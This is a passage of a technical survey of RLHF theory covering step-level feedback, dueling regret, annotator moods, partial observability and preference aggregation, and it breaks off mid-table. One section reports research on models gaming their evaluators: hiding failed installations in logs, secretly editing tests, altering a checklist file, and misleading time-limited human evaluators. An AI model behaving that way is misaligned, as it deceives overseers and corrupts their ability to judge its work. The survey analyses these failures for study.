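Feedback during a response can make learning much faster. Kausik and colleagues illustrate this with a combination lock. Suppose the lock has four digits with ten options each. If the learner finds out only at the end whether the whole code is right, it may need 10,000 tries. If the lock clicks whenever a digit and all the digits before it are correct, the learner can find the digits one at a time, with at most ten tries per digit, or 40 in total.

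The advantage is smaller if we count labels, because an annotator who acts as the lock has to give feedback four times per try, which makes up to 160 judgments instead of 10,000. If clicks are also faint, so that the learner hears a correct one only half the time, it must test each option about seven times to have less than a 1% chance of missing the right one. The totals then rise to about 280 tries with clicks and 70,000 without them.

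The regret bounds show the same contrast. With $A$ options per digit, $H$ digits and feedback only at the end, no algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than

$$\sqrt{A^H T}$$

over $T$ tries, if the signal may be arbitrarily faint. For the four-digit lock this is $100\sqrt{T}$. Each additional digit multiplies it by about 3.2.

With a click at every digit, Kausik and colleagues prove a much better bound for GOLF, an existing algorithm. GOLF estimates how much reward is still obtainable after each partial code and each possible next digit. The estimates for neighboring steps have to agree, since the value of an action should equal its immediate reward plus the value of what follows. GOLF discards estimates that violate this too badly on the data. Its regret is at most of order

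$$pH\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{HABE}}\, d_C\, T}.$$

Here $d_C$ is the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate all the candidate estimates, and it grows in proportion to the number of digits. The history-aware Bellman-eluder dimension, $d_{\mathrm{HABE}}$, measures how hard it is to correct the estimate at one step once the estimates for earlier steps are nearly right. For the lock it equals 10, because a learner that knows the first three digits has only ten options left for the fourth. Earlier researchers used a measure that does not account for this order and is at least 9,998 for the lock, so the older theory predicted no benefit from the clicks. Going from four digits to eight multiplies the bound by 100 when feedback comes at the end, but by about 6 with clicks.

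### The POR-UCRL bound

The bound for GOLF is most useful when the reward builds up step by step, as it does in the lock. For more general rewards, Kausik and colleagues propose POR-UCRL, which learns from cardinal feedback. The algorithm keeps every reward function and every model of the environment that fits the data well enough. In each episode it runs the policy with the highest value under any of them. Either this policy is good, or the episode provides evidence against the model that made it look good.

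Apart from logarithmic factors and constants such as the scale of the rewards, POR-UCRL's regret after $T$ episodes is, with high probability, at most of order

$$\sqrt{T}\,\Big(pS\sqrt{AH} + \sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}_p}\sqrt{d_{C,h}\,d_{E,h}}\Big),$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. The first term is the cost of learning how actions change the environment. The sum is the cost of learning the reward at each feedback time. As before, $d_{C,h}$ reflects the number of possible reward functions. The eluder dimension $d_{E,h}$ is roughly the length of the longest series of histories in which each reward could still surprise a learner that knew all the earlier ones. If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, both quantities are about $d$.

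POR-UCRL uses the full history only to predict rewards, which keeps the first term from being exponential in the episode length. It would be simpler to treat the entire history as the state and run an ordinary algorithm, but the number of states would then be of order $(SA)^H$.

This saving matters little for a language model, because its state is already the full text so far and $S$ is astronomically large either way. But the learner knows in advance how adding a token changes the text. When the learner knows how actions change the environment, the first term shrinks to one that depends only on the number of feedback times and the scale of the rewards. The learner still has to learn how annotators react, which is the remaining difficulty.

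POR-UCRL's bound on the lock is exponential even with a click at every digit, because the eluder dimension is at least 10 for the first digit and at least 10,000 for the fourth. POR-UCRL estimates the reward at each step separately, so its analysis doesn't use the fact that a click at the fourth digit requires the first three to be right. Kausik and colleagues conclude that the algorithm does exponentially worse than the ideal solution, but they prove only that its upper bound is exponential.

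POR-UCRL can do much better than its bound. Suppose that a correct digit always produces an audible click and that one silent try is enough to rule out an option. POR-UCRL then picks a code that could still produce four clicks. Once a first digit of 3 has produced a click, a code with any other first digit can produce at most three, so the algorithm keeps the 3 and moves on to the second digit. It opens the lock within 40 tries. The paper's practical advice is to prefer methods like GOLF when feedback has a step-by-step structure, but this example weakens that advice because it rests on comparing upper bounds.

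A related recommendation is to estimate the values at all steps with one network instead of a separate network for each. Separate networks can represent combinations that no lock could produce, such as a click at the fourth digit after a wrong first digit, and the learner would need data to rule them out.

### Feedback on steps in mathematics

Process supervision, in which people judge each step of a solution instead of only the final result, is the closest real counterpart to the clicks. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels for individual steps. They found that this feedback worked significantly better than feedback on final results for MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and their best model solved 78% of a representative subset.

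Other early results were less favorable. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* reports that rewarding individual steps improved accuracy on GSM8K, a set of simpler problems, but reduced it on MATH. The results also depended heavily on how the step rewards were combined into one number. PORRL adds them up, so its theory gives no guidance on this choice. Both sets of experiments used language models that are now several generations old.

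Labeling steps is also expensive, as *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out, and the labels are usually cardinal. *PSPO* (2024) labels each step negative, neutral or positive, and uses the predicted probability of "positive" as the reward. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't apply, because nobody compares two steps. PORRL allows duels at intermediate steps, but these would be hard to carry out. If one solution uses algebra and another geometry, an annotator has no obvious way to compare their third steps.

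These experiments test only the value of more frequent feedback. They aren't evidence for hidden internal states, because whether a step in a proof is correct doesn't depend on the annotator's mood.

### Why a duel is not an ordinary reward

Developers often collect comparisons instead of ratings, so it would be convenient to run an algorithm for cardinal feedback on duels. The measure of success is different, though. As in dueling bandits, regret counts both policies:

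$$\text{regret per round} = V(\pi^*) - \frac{V(\pi_1) + V(\pi_2)}{2},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

The obvious method is to treat the two policies as one policy whose reward is the first response's reward minus the second's. Suppose a good policy has value 1 and a bad one has value 0.

| First policy | Second policy | Expected reward difference | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 0 | 0 |
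| Good | Bad | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bad | Good | −1 | 0.5 |
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 1 |

The combined reward is largest when a good policy is paired with a bad one, so an algorithm that maximizes it will settle on that pair. The regret is then 0.5 per round, or 500 over 1,000 rounds. Two good policies would incur no regret, but their expected difference is zero, so the algorithm treats them as a poor result. Kausik and colleagues prove that this failure occurs whenever policies differ in value, for every algorithm that successfully maximizes the combined reward; a more efficient algorithm just finds the bad policy sooner. (Their proof adds the two policies' losses instead of averaging them, which doubles the regret.)

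One way around this is to compare every new policy with the same baseline. The feedback then improves only when the new policy does, so an ordinary algorithm can find a good policy. But users keep seeing the baseline's responses. If the baseline has value 0.6 and the best policy has value 1, regret is at least 0.2 in every round.

The paper's own solution changes how the algorithm chooses the pair:

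1. It keeps every model of the rewards and the environment that fits the data so far.
2. It keeps a policy as a candidate only if the policy is optimal under at least one of these models.
3. Among all pairs of candidates, it runs the pair whose difference in value the models disagree about most.
4. It adds the result of the duel to the data and repeats the process.

A duel between two candidates can still incur regret, but only if it is informative. If $\pi_1$ is a candidate, its value under some remaining model is at least as high as that of $\pi^*$, so the amount by which $\pi_1$ falls short of $\pi^*$ cannot exceed the models' disagreement about those two policies. With high probability $\pi^*$ is itself a candidate, and the algorithm chose the pair with the most disagreement, so the disagreement about the chosen pair is at least as large. The same argument applies to $\pi_2$. Either policy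 can therefore be far from optimal only if the models disagree a lot about the chosen pair, in which case the learner gains information from the duel.

For example, suppose three policies have values 1, 0.9 and 0. Once the data rule out the worst policy, a duel between the other two adds only 0.05 to the regret. Once the data also rule out the second, the best policy duels itself and regret stops growing. Pacchiano and colleagues used the same idea in *Dueling RL* for one specific model, and Kausik and colleagues extend it to a large class of optimistic algorithms.

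They state that with POR-UCRL's method of choosing plausible models, dueling regret has the same bound as cardinal regret. This relies on a lemma that the eluder dimension of reward differences is at most nine times that of the rewards. But the lemma is not true in general. Its proof uses the inequality $a^2 + b^2 \le 2(a+b)^2$, which fails for $a = 1$ and $b = -1$.

The eluder dimension of reward differences can be much larger than that of the rewards themselves. Suppose there are 1,000 responses and 1,000 possible reward functions. Function $k$ gives every response $10k$ points, plus one extra point for response $k$. The exact score of any single response identifies the correct function, so the eluder dimension of the rewards is at most 2. In a duel, the $10k$ points cancel, so the learner has to search for the one response with the extra point, and the eluder dimension of the differences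 is nearly 1,000. The dueling bound therefore has to use the eluder dimension of the differences. The choice matters little when rewards are weighted sums of known features.

The algorithm is also impractical for a language model as it stands, because steps 2 and 3 require searching over all policies and all plausible models. Kausik and colleagues present it as a guide for designing practical methods.

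### When mood changes between readings

The bounds so far assume that the same text always leads to the same internal state. If the state varies at random, the Bradley-Terry model can fail for the annotator's overall choice probabilities, even when it holds exactly within each state.

Suppose response A contains jokes and response B is plain. When annotators are in a good mood, A's reward is 4 points higher than B's. When they are in a bad mood, it is 1 point lower. If both moods are equally common, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

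$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(4) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-1) = \tfrac12(0.982) + \tfrac12(0.269) = 0.625.$$

The average difference in reward is 1.5 points, for which Bradley-Terry predicts a win rate of $\sigma(1.5) = 0.818$. A's win rate averaged over moods differs from this prediction because the logistic curve flattens out. In a good mood, A's reward is higher by a wide margin, but its win rate can't rise above 1.

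A developer who sees only the 0.625 rate would fit a gap of 0.51 points, about a third of the true average. The ranking can also reverse. If annotators are in a good mood only 30% of the time, A is better by 0.5 points on average but wins only 48% of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks B first. This is the same effect as in the Pell Grant example, except that here the variation can occur within one person.

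Switching to ratings doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one response has a reward of 4 when the annotator is in a good mood and −1 when they are in a bad mood, and another always has a reward of 1. If the moods are equally common, the first response has the higher average reward, 1.5 against 1. But the first gets a thumbs up 62.5% of the time, while the second gets one 73.1% of the time. A learner that fits one score to each thumbs-up rate would choose the second, which has the lower average reward.

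This affects the guarantees for PORRL. Kausik and colleagues assume that the internal state is a deterministic function of the history, but say in a footnote to the published paper that their theory doesn't need this simplification. However, their proof for POR-UCRL requires the average feedback for a history to equal the link function applied to its reward. In the example, the average feedback for the variable response is 0.625, while the link function applied to its average reward gives 0.818. The footnote is correct if the link function is a straight line, but not if it is logistic.

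### What a whole-response reward model already covers

With a deterministic internal state, the reward at step $h$ is

$$f_h(\tau[h]) = r_h\big(s_h,\; g_h(\tau[h-1]),\; a_h\big),$$

where $\tau[h]$ is the text and actions up to that step. Everything on the right-hand side follows from the text and actions, so the reward is an ordinary function of what the policy wrote. The learner doesn't know this function in advance, but nothing about the annotator remains hidden once it has learned it. In the lock, for instance, the "internal state" is just the digits that the learner itself has entered.

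A standard reward model reads the whole response before scoring it, so it can already represent such a function. For example, it can learn that a condescending opening makes annotators rate the rest lower, without an explicit variable for irritation. So if annotators give feedback only at the end, deterministic PORRL assumes at least as much about their preferences as standard RLHF does. Its contribution is to analyze how quickly a learner can find a good policy and how much it helps to get feedback at intermediate steps.

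This is consistent with an example in the paper that Kausik and colleagues use to argue that ignoring internal states can be bad for alignment. The example shows that a policy needs memory. A light starts out red and then turns red or green at random at each step. The policy must press the left button until the light first turns green, and the right button from then on. A policy with a memory of past colors can always succeed. One that uses only the current color and the time succeeds at most 75% of the time, because a red light at the third step doesn't reveal whether the light was green at the second. A language model that reads the entire conversation already has the memory it needs, as long as the conversation fits into its input.

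Many ordinary changes in an annotator's condition don't depend on the text. The same annotator may judge an identical response differently on Monday and Tuesday, which repeated ratings can reveal. The general definition of PORRL allows this because the generator can be random, but the main guarantees don't cover it when the link function is curved. Even the general definition excludes an annotator who gets tired over an afternoon, because it assumes the internal state depends only on what happens within one episode. PORRL also doesn't model annotators who lack information about what the policy did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* covers that case.

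If internal states were random, feedback could also help a policy choose later actions in the same episode. The paper's policies can't use it this way because they choose each action only from the text and actions so far. Suppose half of users want short answers and half want long ones, and each user rates two paragraphs. A thumbs down after a long first paragraph would show that the user wants something shorter. A policy that used this rating could please every user with the second paragraph, while one that ignored it would please only half. If the text determined the internal state, the rating would add no information about the user.

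Kausik and colleagues report no experiments. They mention an anonymous 2024 manuscript on multi-step reasoning that they say describes training within their framework, first of a reward model on comparisons and then of a policy on its rewards. To show that hidden states matter in RLHF data, an experiment would have to change the annotator's state while keeping the response the same. For example, researchers could have annotators read either a frustrating or a pleasant exchange before judging identical pairs of responses. If preference rates differed between the two groups, a reward model given only the responses could not predict both sets of judgments.

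## When the annotator sees only part of what the model did

In PORRL, the annotator has reactions that the learner cannot see. The reverse can also happen, when the learner has a complete record of what the policy did but the annotator sees only part of it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case from 2017, in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Annotators watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. They wanted the hand to grasp the ball and answered sincerely, but they still rewarded it for failing to do so.

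When a language model uses tools, annotators often see only part of what it did. A chatbot's user sees the answer but usually not the web pages it was based on, and a coding agent can produce thousands of lines of logs that nobody has time to read.

### Choosing by what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an annotator with a fixed reward and incomplete evidence. The model has four parts:

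- The trajectory $\tau$ has a true total reward, called its return, $G(\tau)$.
- The observation $o(\tau)$ is the part of the trajectory that the annotator sees.
- The belief $B(\tau' \mid o)$ is the probability that the annotator gives to each possible trajectory $\tau'$ after seeing $o$.
- The choice depends on the average return under this belief.

The apparent return of a trajectory is therefore

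$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(\tau))}\big[G(\tau')\big],$$

and the annotator prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability $\sigma\big(G_{\mathrm{obs}}(\tau_1) - G_{\mathrm{obs}}(\tau_2)\big)$.

This is the Bradley-Terry model with apparent returns in place of true ones. If each trajectory always produces the same observation, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$ up to a constant. As with the invented citation that nobody checked, the model fits the data perfectly, and the data doesn't reveal the mistake. DPO has the same problem, and a general preference model would reproduce the same mistaken choices. Training maximizes $J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi)$, the policy's average apparent return, but the developer wants a high average true return, $J(\pi)$.

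Missing evidence does no harm on average if the annotator knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about it. For example, someone who knows that a policy always hides its errors will treat a suspiciously clean log as a failure. Lang, Foote and colleagues prove that $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ equals $J$ for an annotator with this knowledge and perfect reasoning, but call the case unrealistic. Training also keeps changing the policy, so the annotator's initially accurate beliefs about it can become wrong.

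### Two ways to look better

An annotator can overestimate or underestimate a trajectory. The two errors are

$$E^+(\tau) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\mathrm{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau)\big), \qquad E^-(\tau) = \max\big(0,\; G(\tau) - G_{\mathrm{obs}}(\tau)\big).$$

Write $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ for their averages over what a policy does. Lang, Foote and colleagues use them to define two kinds of failure relative to a reference policy:

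- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher $\bar E^+$ and a higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$. It looks better, and annotators overestimate it more.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower $\bar E^-$ and a lower $J$. Annotators underestimate it less, but it is worse.

Neither definition requires the policy to have intentions. The paper illustrates overjustification with a PhD student who meets with an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes, but spends the whole hour explaining it and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

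The main theorem compares two policies: $\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}$, which is optimal for apparent return but not for true return, and $\pi^*$, which is optimal for true return but not for apparent return. If observations are deterministic, $\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to $\pi^*$.

The proof is short. For any trajectory at least one of the two errors is zero, so $E^+ - E^-$ equals $G_{\mathrm{obs}} - G$. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

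$$J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

Going from $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}$ raises $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side increases. The right side can increase only if $\bar E^+$ rises or $\bar E^-$ falls. If $\bar E^+$ rises, the policy shows deceptive inflation, because its apparent return is also higher. If $\bar E^-$ falls, it shows overjustification, because its true return is also lower.

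The theorem leaves out ties. Suppose an annotator is certain that any program that passes its tests is correct. A policy that secretly edits the tests then looks exactly as good as one that writes correct programs, and RLHF has no reason to prefer either. The cheating policy doesn't meet the definition of deceptive inflation, because its apparent return is equal rather than higher. (The paper's appendix restates the theorem without excluding ties, and this case is a counterexample to that version.)

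### Hiding a failed installation

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The annotator sees only the log. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, but it loses one more point if it does so and the installation fails.

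If the log shows that the agent installed the drivers but contains nothing about CUDA, the agent either stopped there, for a return of 1, or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error, for a return of −5. The annotator's suspicion is the probability they assign to the second explanation. At a suspicion of 50%, they would estimate the return at −2. A visible failure has a return of −4, so hiding the error makes a failure look 2 points better.

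| Chance that CUDA installs | Suspicion | What the policy does after the drivers | True return | Apparent return | Over-estimation | Under-estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 50% | Installs, logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | Installs, hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | Stops | 1.0 | −4.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 90% | Installs, logs errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
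| 10% | 90% | Installs, hides errors | −3.4 | −2.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

If installing CUDA succeeds half the time, the best policy is to try it and log any errors. RLHF instead selects the policy that hides errors, because that policy appears to be worth 4.5 points. This deceptive inflation stops being favored only when the annotator's suspicion of a silent log exceeds 83%, the point at which a silent log looks as bad as a visible failure.

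When CUDA installation rarely succeeds, the best policy installs the drivers and stops. But a highly suspicious annotator assumes that missing log output hides a failure, so RLHF selects the policy that tries to install CUDA and logs the likely error. This behavior, called overjustification, scores 3.5 points lower than the best policy.

In the second case, no amount of suspicion solves the problem. When suspicion is below 83%, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, and above 83% it selects the one that logs them. It never selects stopping, because stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while trying and hiding errors produces the same log at worst and a visible success at best. The same thing happens whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third.

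Annotators can't always fix this by choosing differently. Suppose outcomes B and C look identical, C is the best, and aiming for C occasionally produces a third, recognizable outcome, A. Whatever the annotators choose, the learned reward gives B and C the same score, so training never favors C. If that score is higher than A's, training favors B, because aiming for C sometimes produces A and aiming for B never does. If it is lower, training favors A.

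### Persuasive answers and correct ones

Experiments in 2024 found related behavior in language models. Lang and Forré describe one by Denison and colleagues, in which a model made a checklist look complete by changing a file without the simulated annotator's knowledge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied people who had limited time or expertise to evaluate a model's answers to questions and its computer programs. After RLHF, the model led them to believe it performed better than it did.

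To test whether an imperfect reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained a model on correctness itself, rewarding it only if its answer was right or its program passed every test. The model was correct more often, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, the reward did not encourage better explanations, so the explanations were generally unconvincing and many evaluators chose "unsure".

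This comparison suggests that the model learned to persuade people when it was wrong because of the flawed reward, rather than because of reinforcement learning in general. It also shows that people can approve of wrong answers and reject correct ones. But developers can use this remedy only when they can check correctness automatically, and they mostly collect human judgments because they can't. The models are also old by now. Newer ones make fewer simple mistakes but attempt longer tasks, which are harder to check.

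### What a known belief model can recover

A developer who knew the annotator's beliefs could have the learner treat approval as evidence about what the annotator thought the policy did, rather than what it actually did. In the robot example, approval would count in favor of grasping the ball rather than placing the hand in front of it.

Lang, Foote and colleagues work out how much this can recover. Even with unlimited comparisons and a perfectly known belief, the choices determine the true return only up to a constant and what they call the ambiguity:

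$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}.$$

$\ker \mathbf{B}$ contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the annotator's belief, for every possible observation. $\operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$ contains the returns that come from summing a reward for each state. A change in both sets gives a different reward function but the same choices.

The CUDA example contains such an ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose that after seeing a success, the annotator thinks it equally likely that the agent did or didn't suppress them. The true reward for success is 10 either way, but a reward function that gives 30 with errors suppressed and −10 without would also average 10, so the annotator would make the same choices. A policy trained on this second reward function would hide errors,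 even though the learner modeled the annotator perfectly.

In another of the paper's examples, the ambiguity disappears. An agent installs the programming language Python, then either stops or tries to install NumPy, an add-on that leaves no message in the log if it installs successfully. A silent log can therefore mean either that the installation succeeded or that the agent never tried it. We can work out the value of stopping from the annotator's judgments of the other logs, and the average value of the two explanations from their judgment of the silent log. If the annotator thinks the explanations are equally likely and rates a silent log 2.5 points above stopping, success must be worth 5 points more than stopping.

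In simulations with four versions of these examples, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner with the correct belief model found it in three, failing only in the first case in the table above. Lang, Foote and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the choices left the reward ambiguous there too. They also prove that when the reward is not ambiguous, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred return. But these tasks have only a handful of possible trajectories, and nobody could list an annotator's beliefs about every possible history of a real computer.

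Lang and Forré therefore assume that people think in features, such as whether an answer is correct or well written. The annotator adds up the features they believe are present, each weighted by how much they value it. Suppose they give 3 points for correctness and 1 for good writing. They can check short answers, so a correct but badly written one gets 3. They can't check long proofs and assume that any well-written one is correct, so it gets 4. A learner given these beliefs can calculate both weights from the two scores, and should score a well-written but wrong proof at 1 instead of 4. From scores for well-written proofs alone, it could calculate only the sum of the weights.

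Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when it leaves no such ambiguity. One sufficient condition is that the annotator's beliefs about the examples vary in enough independent ways to cover every combination of features that can occur. This suggests including examples that annotators can judge well, even if the goal is to train a model on harder ones.

The learner still has to know which features a proof really has. A developer who could detect correctness in long proofs would already have solved much of the problem. Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of a large pretrained model instead. These needn't match human concepts one for one, as long as the new belief model built from them is complete and can represent every set of values, with the resulting feedback, that the true belief model allows. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper doesn't test it.

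### Judging a step by what comes next

Annotators can see everything that has happened and still have to guess what will happen next. This matters when they compare segments, which are short parts of a longer task. The usual model assumes that they add up the rewards within each segment, called the partial return:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\tau_1} r - \sum_{\tau_2} r\Big).$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a segment by its regret. Here regret measures how far one segment falls short of the best possible behavior, whereas in dueling bandits it measures the losses of a whole learning process. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward obtainable from situation $s$ onward. If actions have predictable effects,

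$$\mathrm{regret}(\tau) = V^*(s_{\mathrm{start}}) - \Big[\sum_{\tau} r + V^*(s_{\mathrm{end}})\Big],$$

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\mathrm{regret}(\tau_2) - \mathrm{regret}(\tau_1)\big).$$

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. One segment shows two steps toward the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The first segment has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first segment 98% of the time.

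The two models give the same result when comparing complete responses to the same prompt, because the responses start from the same point and nothing follows them. Their results can differ for a single message in a conversation or one stage of an agent's work, when later events matter.

Knox and colleagues tested the models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who first learned the rewards in a simple delivery game. The regret model predicted their choices better, with a loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses roughly correspond to giving each recorded choice a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively, so neither model predicted individual choices well. Both models led to nearly optimal policies with plenty of data, but the regret model did so more often with small datasets.

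If people judge by regret, a developer who fits the usual partial return model learns the optimal advantage function and mistakes it for the reward. The optimal advantage of an action, $A^*(s,a)$, is the expected total reward from taking it and then acting optimally, minus $V^*(s)$. It is zero for the best action and negative for any other. A segment's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed, so the regret model has the same form as the partial return model, with advantages in place of rewards.

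*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies this mistake, partly to explain why the usual model often works well although it describes people poorly. If the advantage estimates are perfect, the mistake is harmless in the original environment, because no policy can collect a total advantage above zero and an optimal policy collects exactly zero.

Estimation errors can undo this. In the robot example, a step toward the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has one of −2. Comparisons between segments of equal length would look the same if every value were 1.5 points higher. Steps toward the goal would then earn 1.5 and steps away would earn −0.5, so a robot could gain a point every two steps by walking back and forth forever without reaching the goal. Advantages also depend on the environment. If someone blocked the best route, the true reward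 of −1 per step would still be right, but the old advantages would still favor that route.

### Beliefs about what the policy can do

The regret model assumes that annotators expect perfect behavior after the segment ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) keeps the regret formula but calculates advantages for the policy the annotator actually expects.

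Suppose a safe action is worth 0 and a risky one leads to a second decision that either wins or loses 10 points. An annotator who expects perfect behavior values the risky action at 10. But if the trained policy makes the wrong second decision 60% of the time, the risky action is worth −2. Similarly, a shorter driving route along a cliff is only good for a car that drives well.

Dandekar and colleagues argue that annotators should ideally hold whatever beliefs lead to the best policy that training can produce from the available comparisons. For noiseless choices between single steps, they prove that misjudging one action by $\delta$ lowers the policy's return by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$. They extend the bound to several mistakes by setting $\delta$ to the largest one. The extended bound is too low if an annotator underrates the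 best action and overrates another in the same situation. Two errors of 1 point can then reverse a true difference of 1.9, so the loss can be almost twice the stated bound.

In their simulations, accurate beliefs about the policy improved results only some of the time. They trained policies to cross a grid with cliffs and made each policy take random actions at a fixed rate. When that rate was 50%, simulated annotators who knew the rate produced an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 from annotators who assumed no random actions. At 30% the advantage was smaller, −3.70 against −4.07. But at 10%, annotators who wrongly assumed no random actions did better, 3.11 against 1.47.

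Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether people's beliefs affect their choices. They randomly assigned participants to watch a simulated self-driving car drive safely, to watch it drift across lanes and crash, or to watch no video. Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Testing a theory of internal states would require a similar experiment that targets moods instead of beliefs.

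Participants who had seen the crashes favored the cautious clips more strongly than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who had seen the crashes would be the more cautious of the two about two-thirds of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the participants who saw no video. The researchers recruited 259 people but analyzed only 138 after attention checks and balancing the groups, and they counted only answers given with extreme confidence.

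The participants' written comments suggest that the videos changed their opinion of the car. But watching a crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general, or have a framing effect, so the study doesn't establish that beliefs about this car caused the difference. The study also used driving clips rather than text.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about a policy's known limitations, or showing them its current behavior at intervals during training. In the CUDA example, this would mean telling annotators how often a failure had recently occurred when the log was silent. The developer would have to check at least some of the full records to find out.

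## When annotators disagree with one another

Telling annotators what a model did corrects some of their judgments, but fully informed people can still want different things. For example, one reader wants a short answer and another wants the reasoning behind it. A reward function may represent each person's preferences even when no single reward function represents the group's.

The Marquis de Condorcet described the classic example in the 1780s. Suppose three equal groups of annotators rank three responses:

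| Group | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Second third | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Last third | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A (2/3) | B (2/3) | C (2/3) |

Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 describe each group's ranking exactly. But the majority preferences form a cycle, so no single set of rewards agrees with all three majorities. Each response wins half of its comparisons overall, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair. Each prediction is wrong by 17 percentage points, and the policy can't learn any group's preferences from the reward.

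A single annotator could produce the same table if their mood varied at random among three and they ranked the responses differently in each. They could also choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

### How often majorities would cycle

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* calculates how likely such cycles are if every annotator independently draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Social choice theorists call this assumption impartial culture. With at least three annotators and $n$ responses, the probability that the majorities contain a cycle is at least

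$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. It therefore approaches 1 quickly as the number of responses grows.

For example, three annotators can rank three responses in 216 combinations, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. Ten responses contain 120 different sets of three, so on average about 6.7 of them form a cycle. A cycle can therefore be almost certain somewhere among many responses, even though any particular three rarely form one. The paper also proves that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows, though more slowly. With three annotators, its probability falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of responses, so four times as many responses roughly halve it.

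Impartial culture is a strange model of annotators, however, because it implies that no response is better than any other. Every pair of responses would split the whole population evenly, and a cycle would arise only by chance in sampling the annotators. With 1,000 annotators, the typical majority would be only about 1.6 percentage points from an even split.

Real annotators have correlated views, since most of them prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. Even a weak shared tendency makes cycles much rarer. Suppose one annotator in ten ranks three responses in the order A, B, C and the others rank them at random. Each pair then splits 55 to 45 on average, and a sample of 1,000 annotators would produce a cycle less than 0.1% of the time. If all the annotators ranked at random, it would happen about 9% of the time.

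The paper defends its assumption by arguing that opinions on subjective questions may be close to uniform. It also reports that about 6% of all possible mixtures of the six rankings of three responses have cyclic majorities. That figure is based on another unmeasured assumption about people, that every mixture is equally likely.

### What a shared reward should respect

A reward model can also fail a group whose majorities don't cycle. Social choice theorists test a method of combining preferences against axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable method should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

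- Pareto optimality: if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some available reward function ranks every pair as the majority does, the learned reward gives that ranking.

Ge and colleagues study linear rewards, which are weighted sums of known features, and assume each annotator ranks responses by such a sum, using their own weights. They prove that training with any loss from a broad convex family, which includes the Bradley-Terry loss, can violate both axioms.

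The next example shows how this can happen. Two-thirds of annotators like detail and accuracy equally, so they rank responses by the sum of the two. The rest like accuracy but dislike detail, so they rank responses by accuracy minus detail. Annotators compare every pair, and the last column gives the Bradley-Terry rewards, with C's reward set to zero.

| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted reward |
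|---|---|---|---|---|---|
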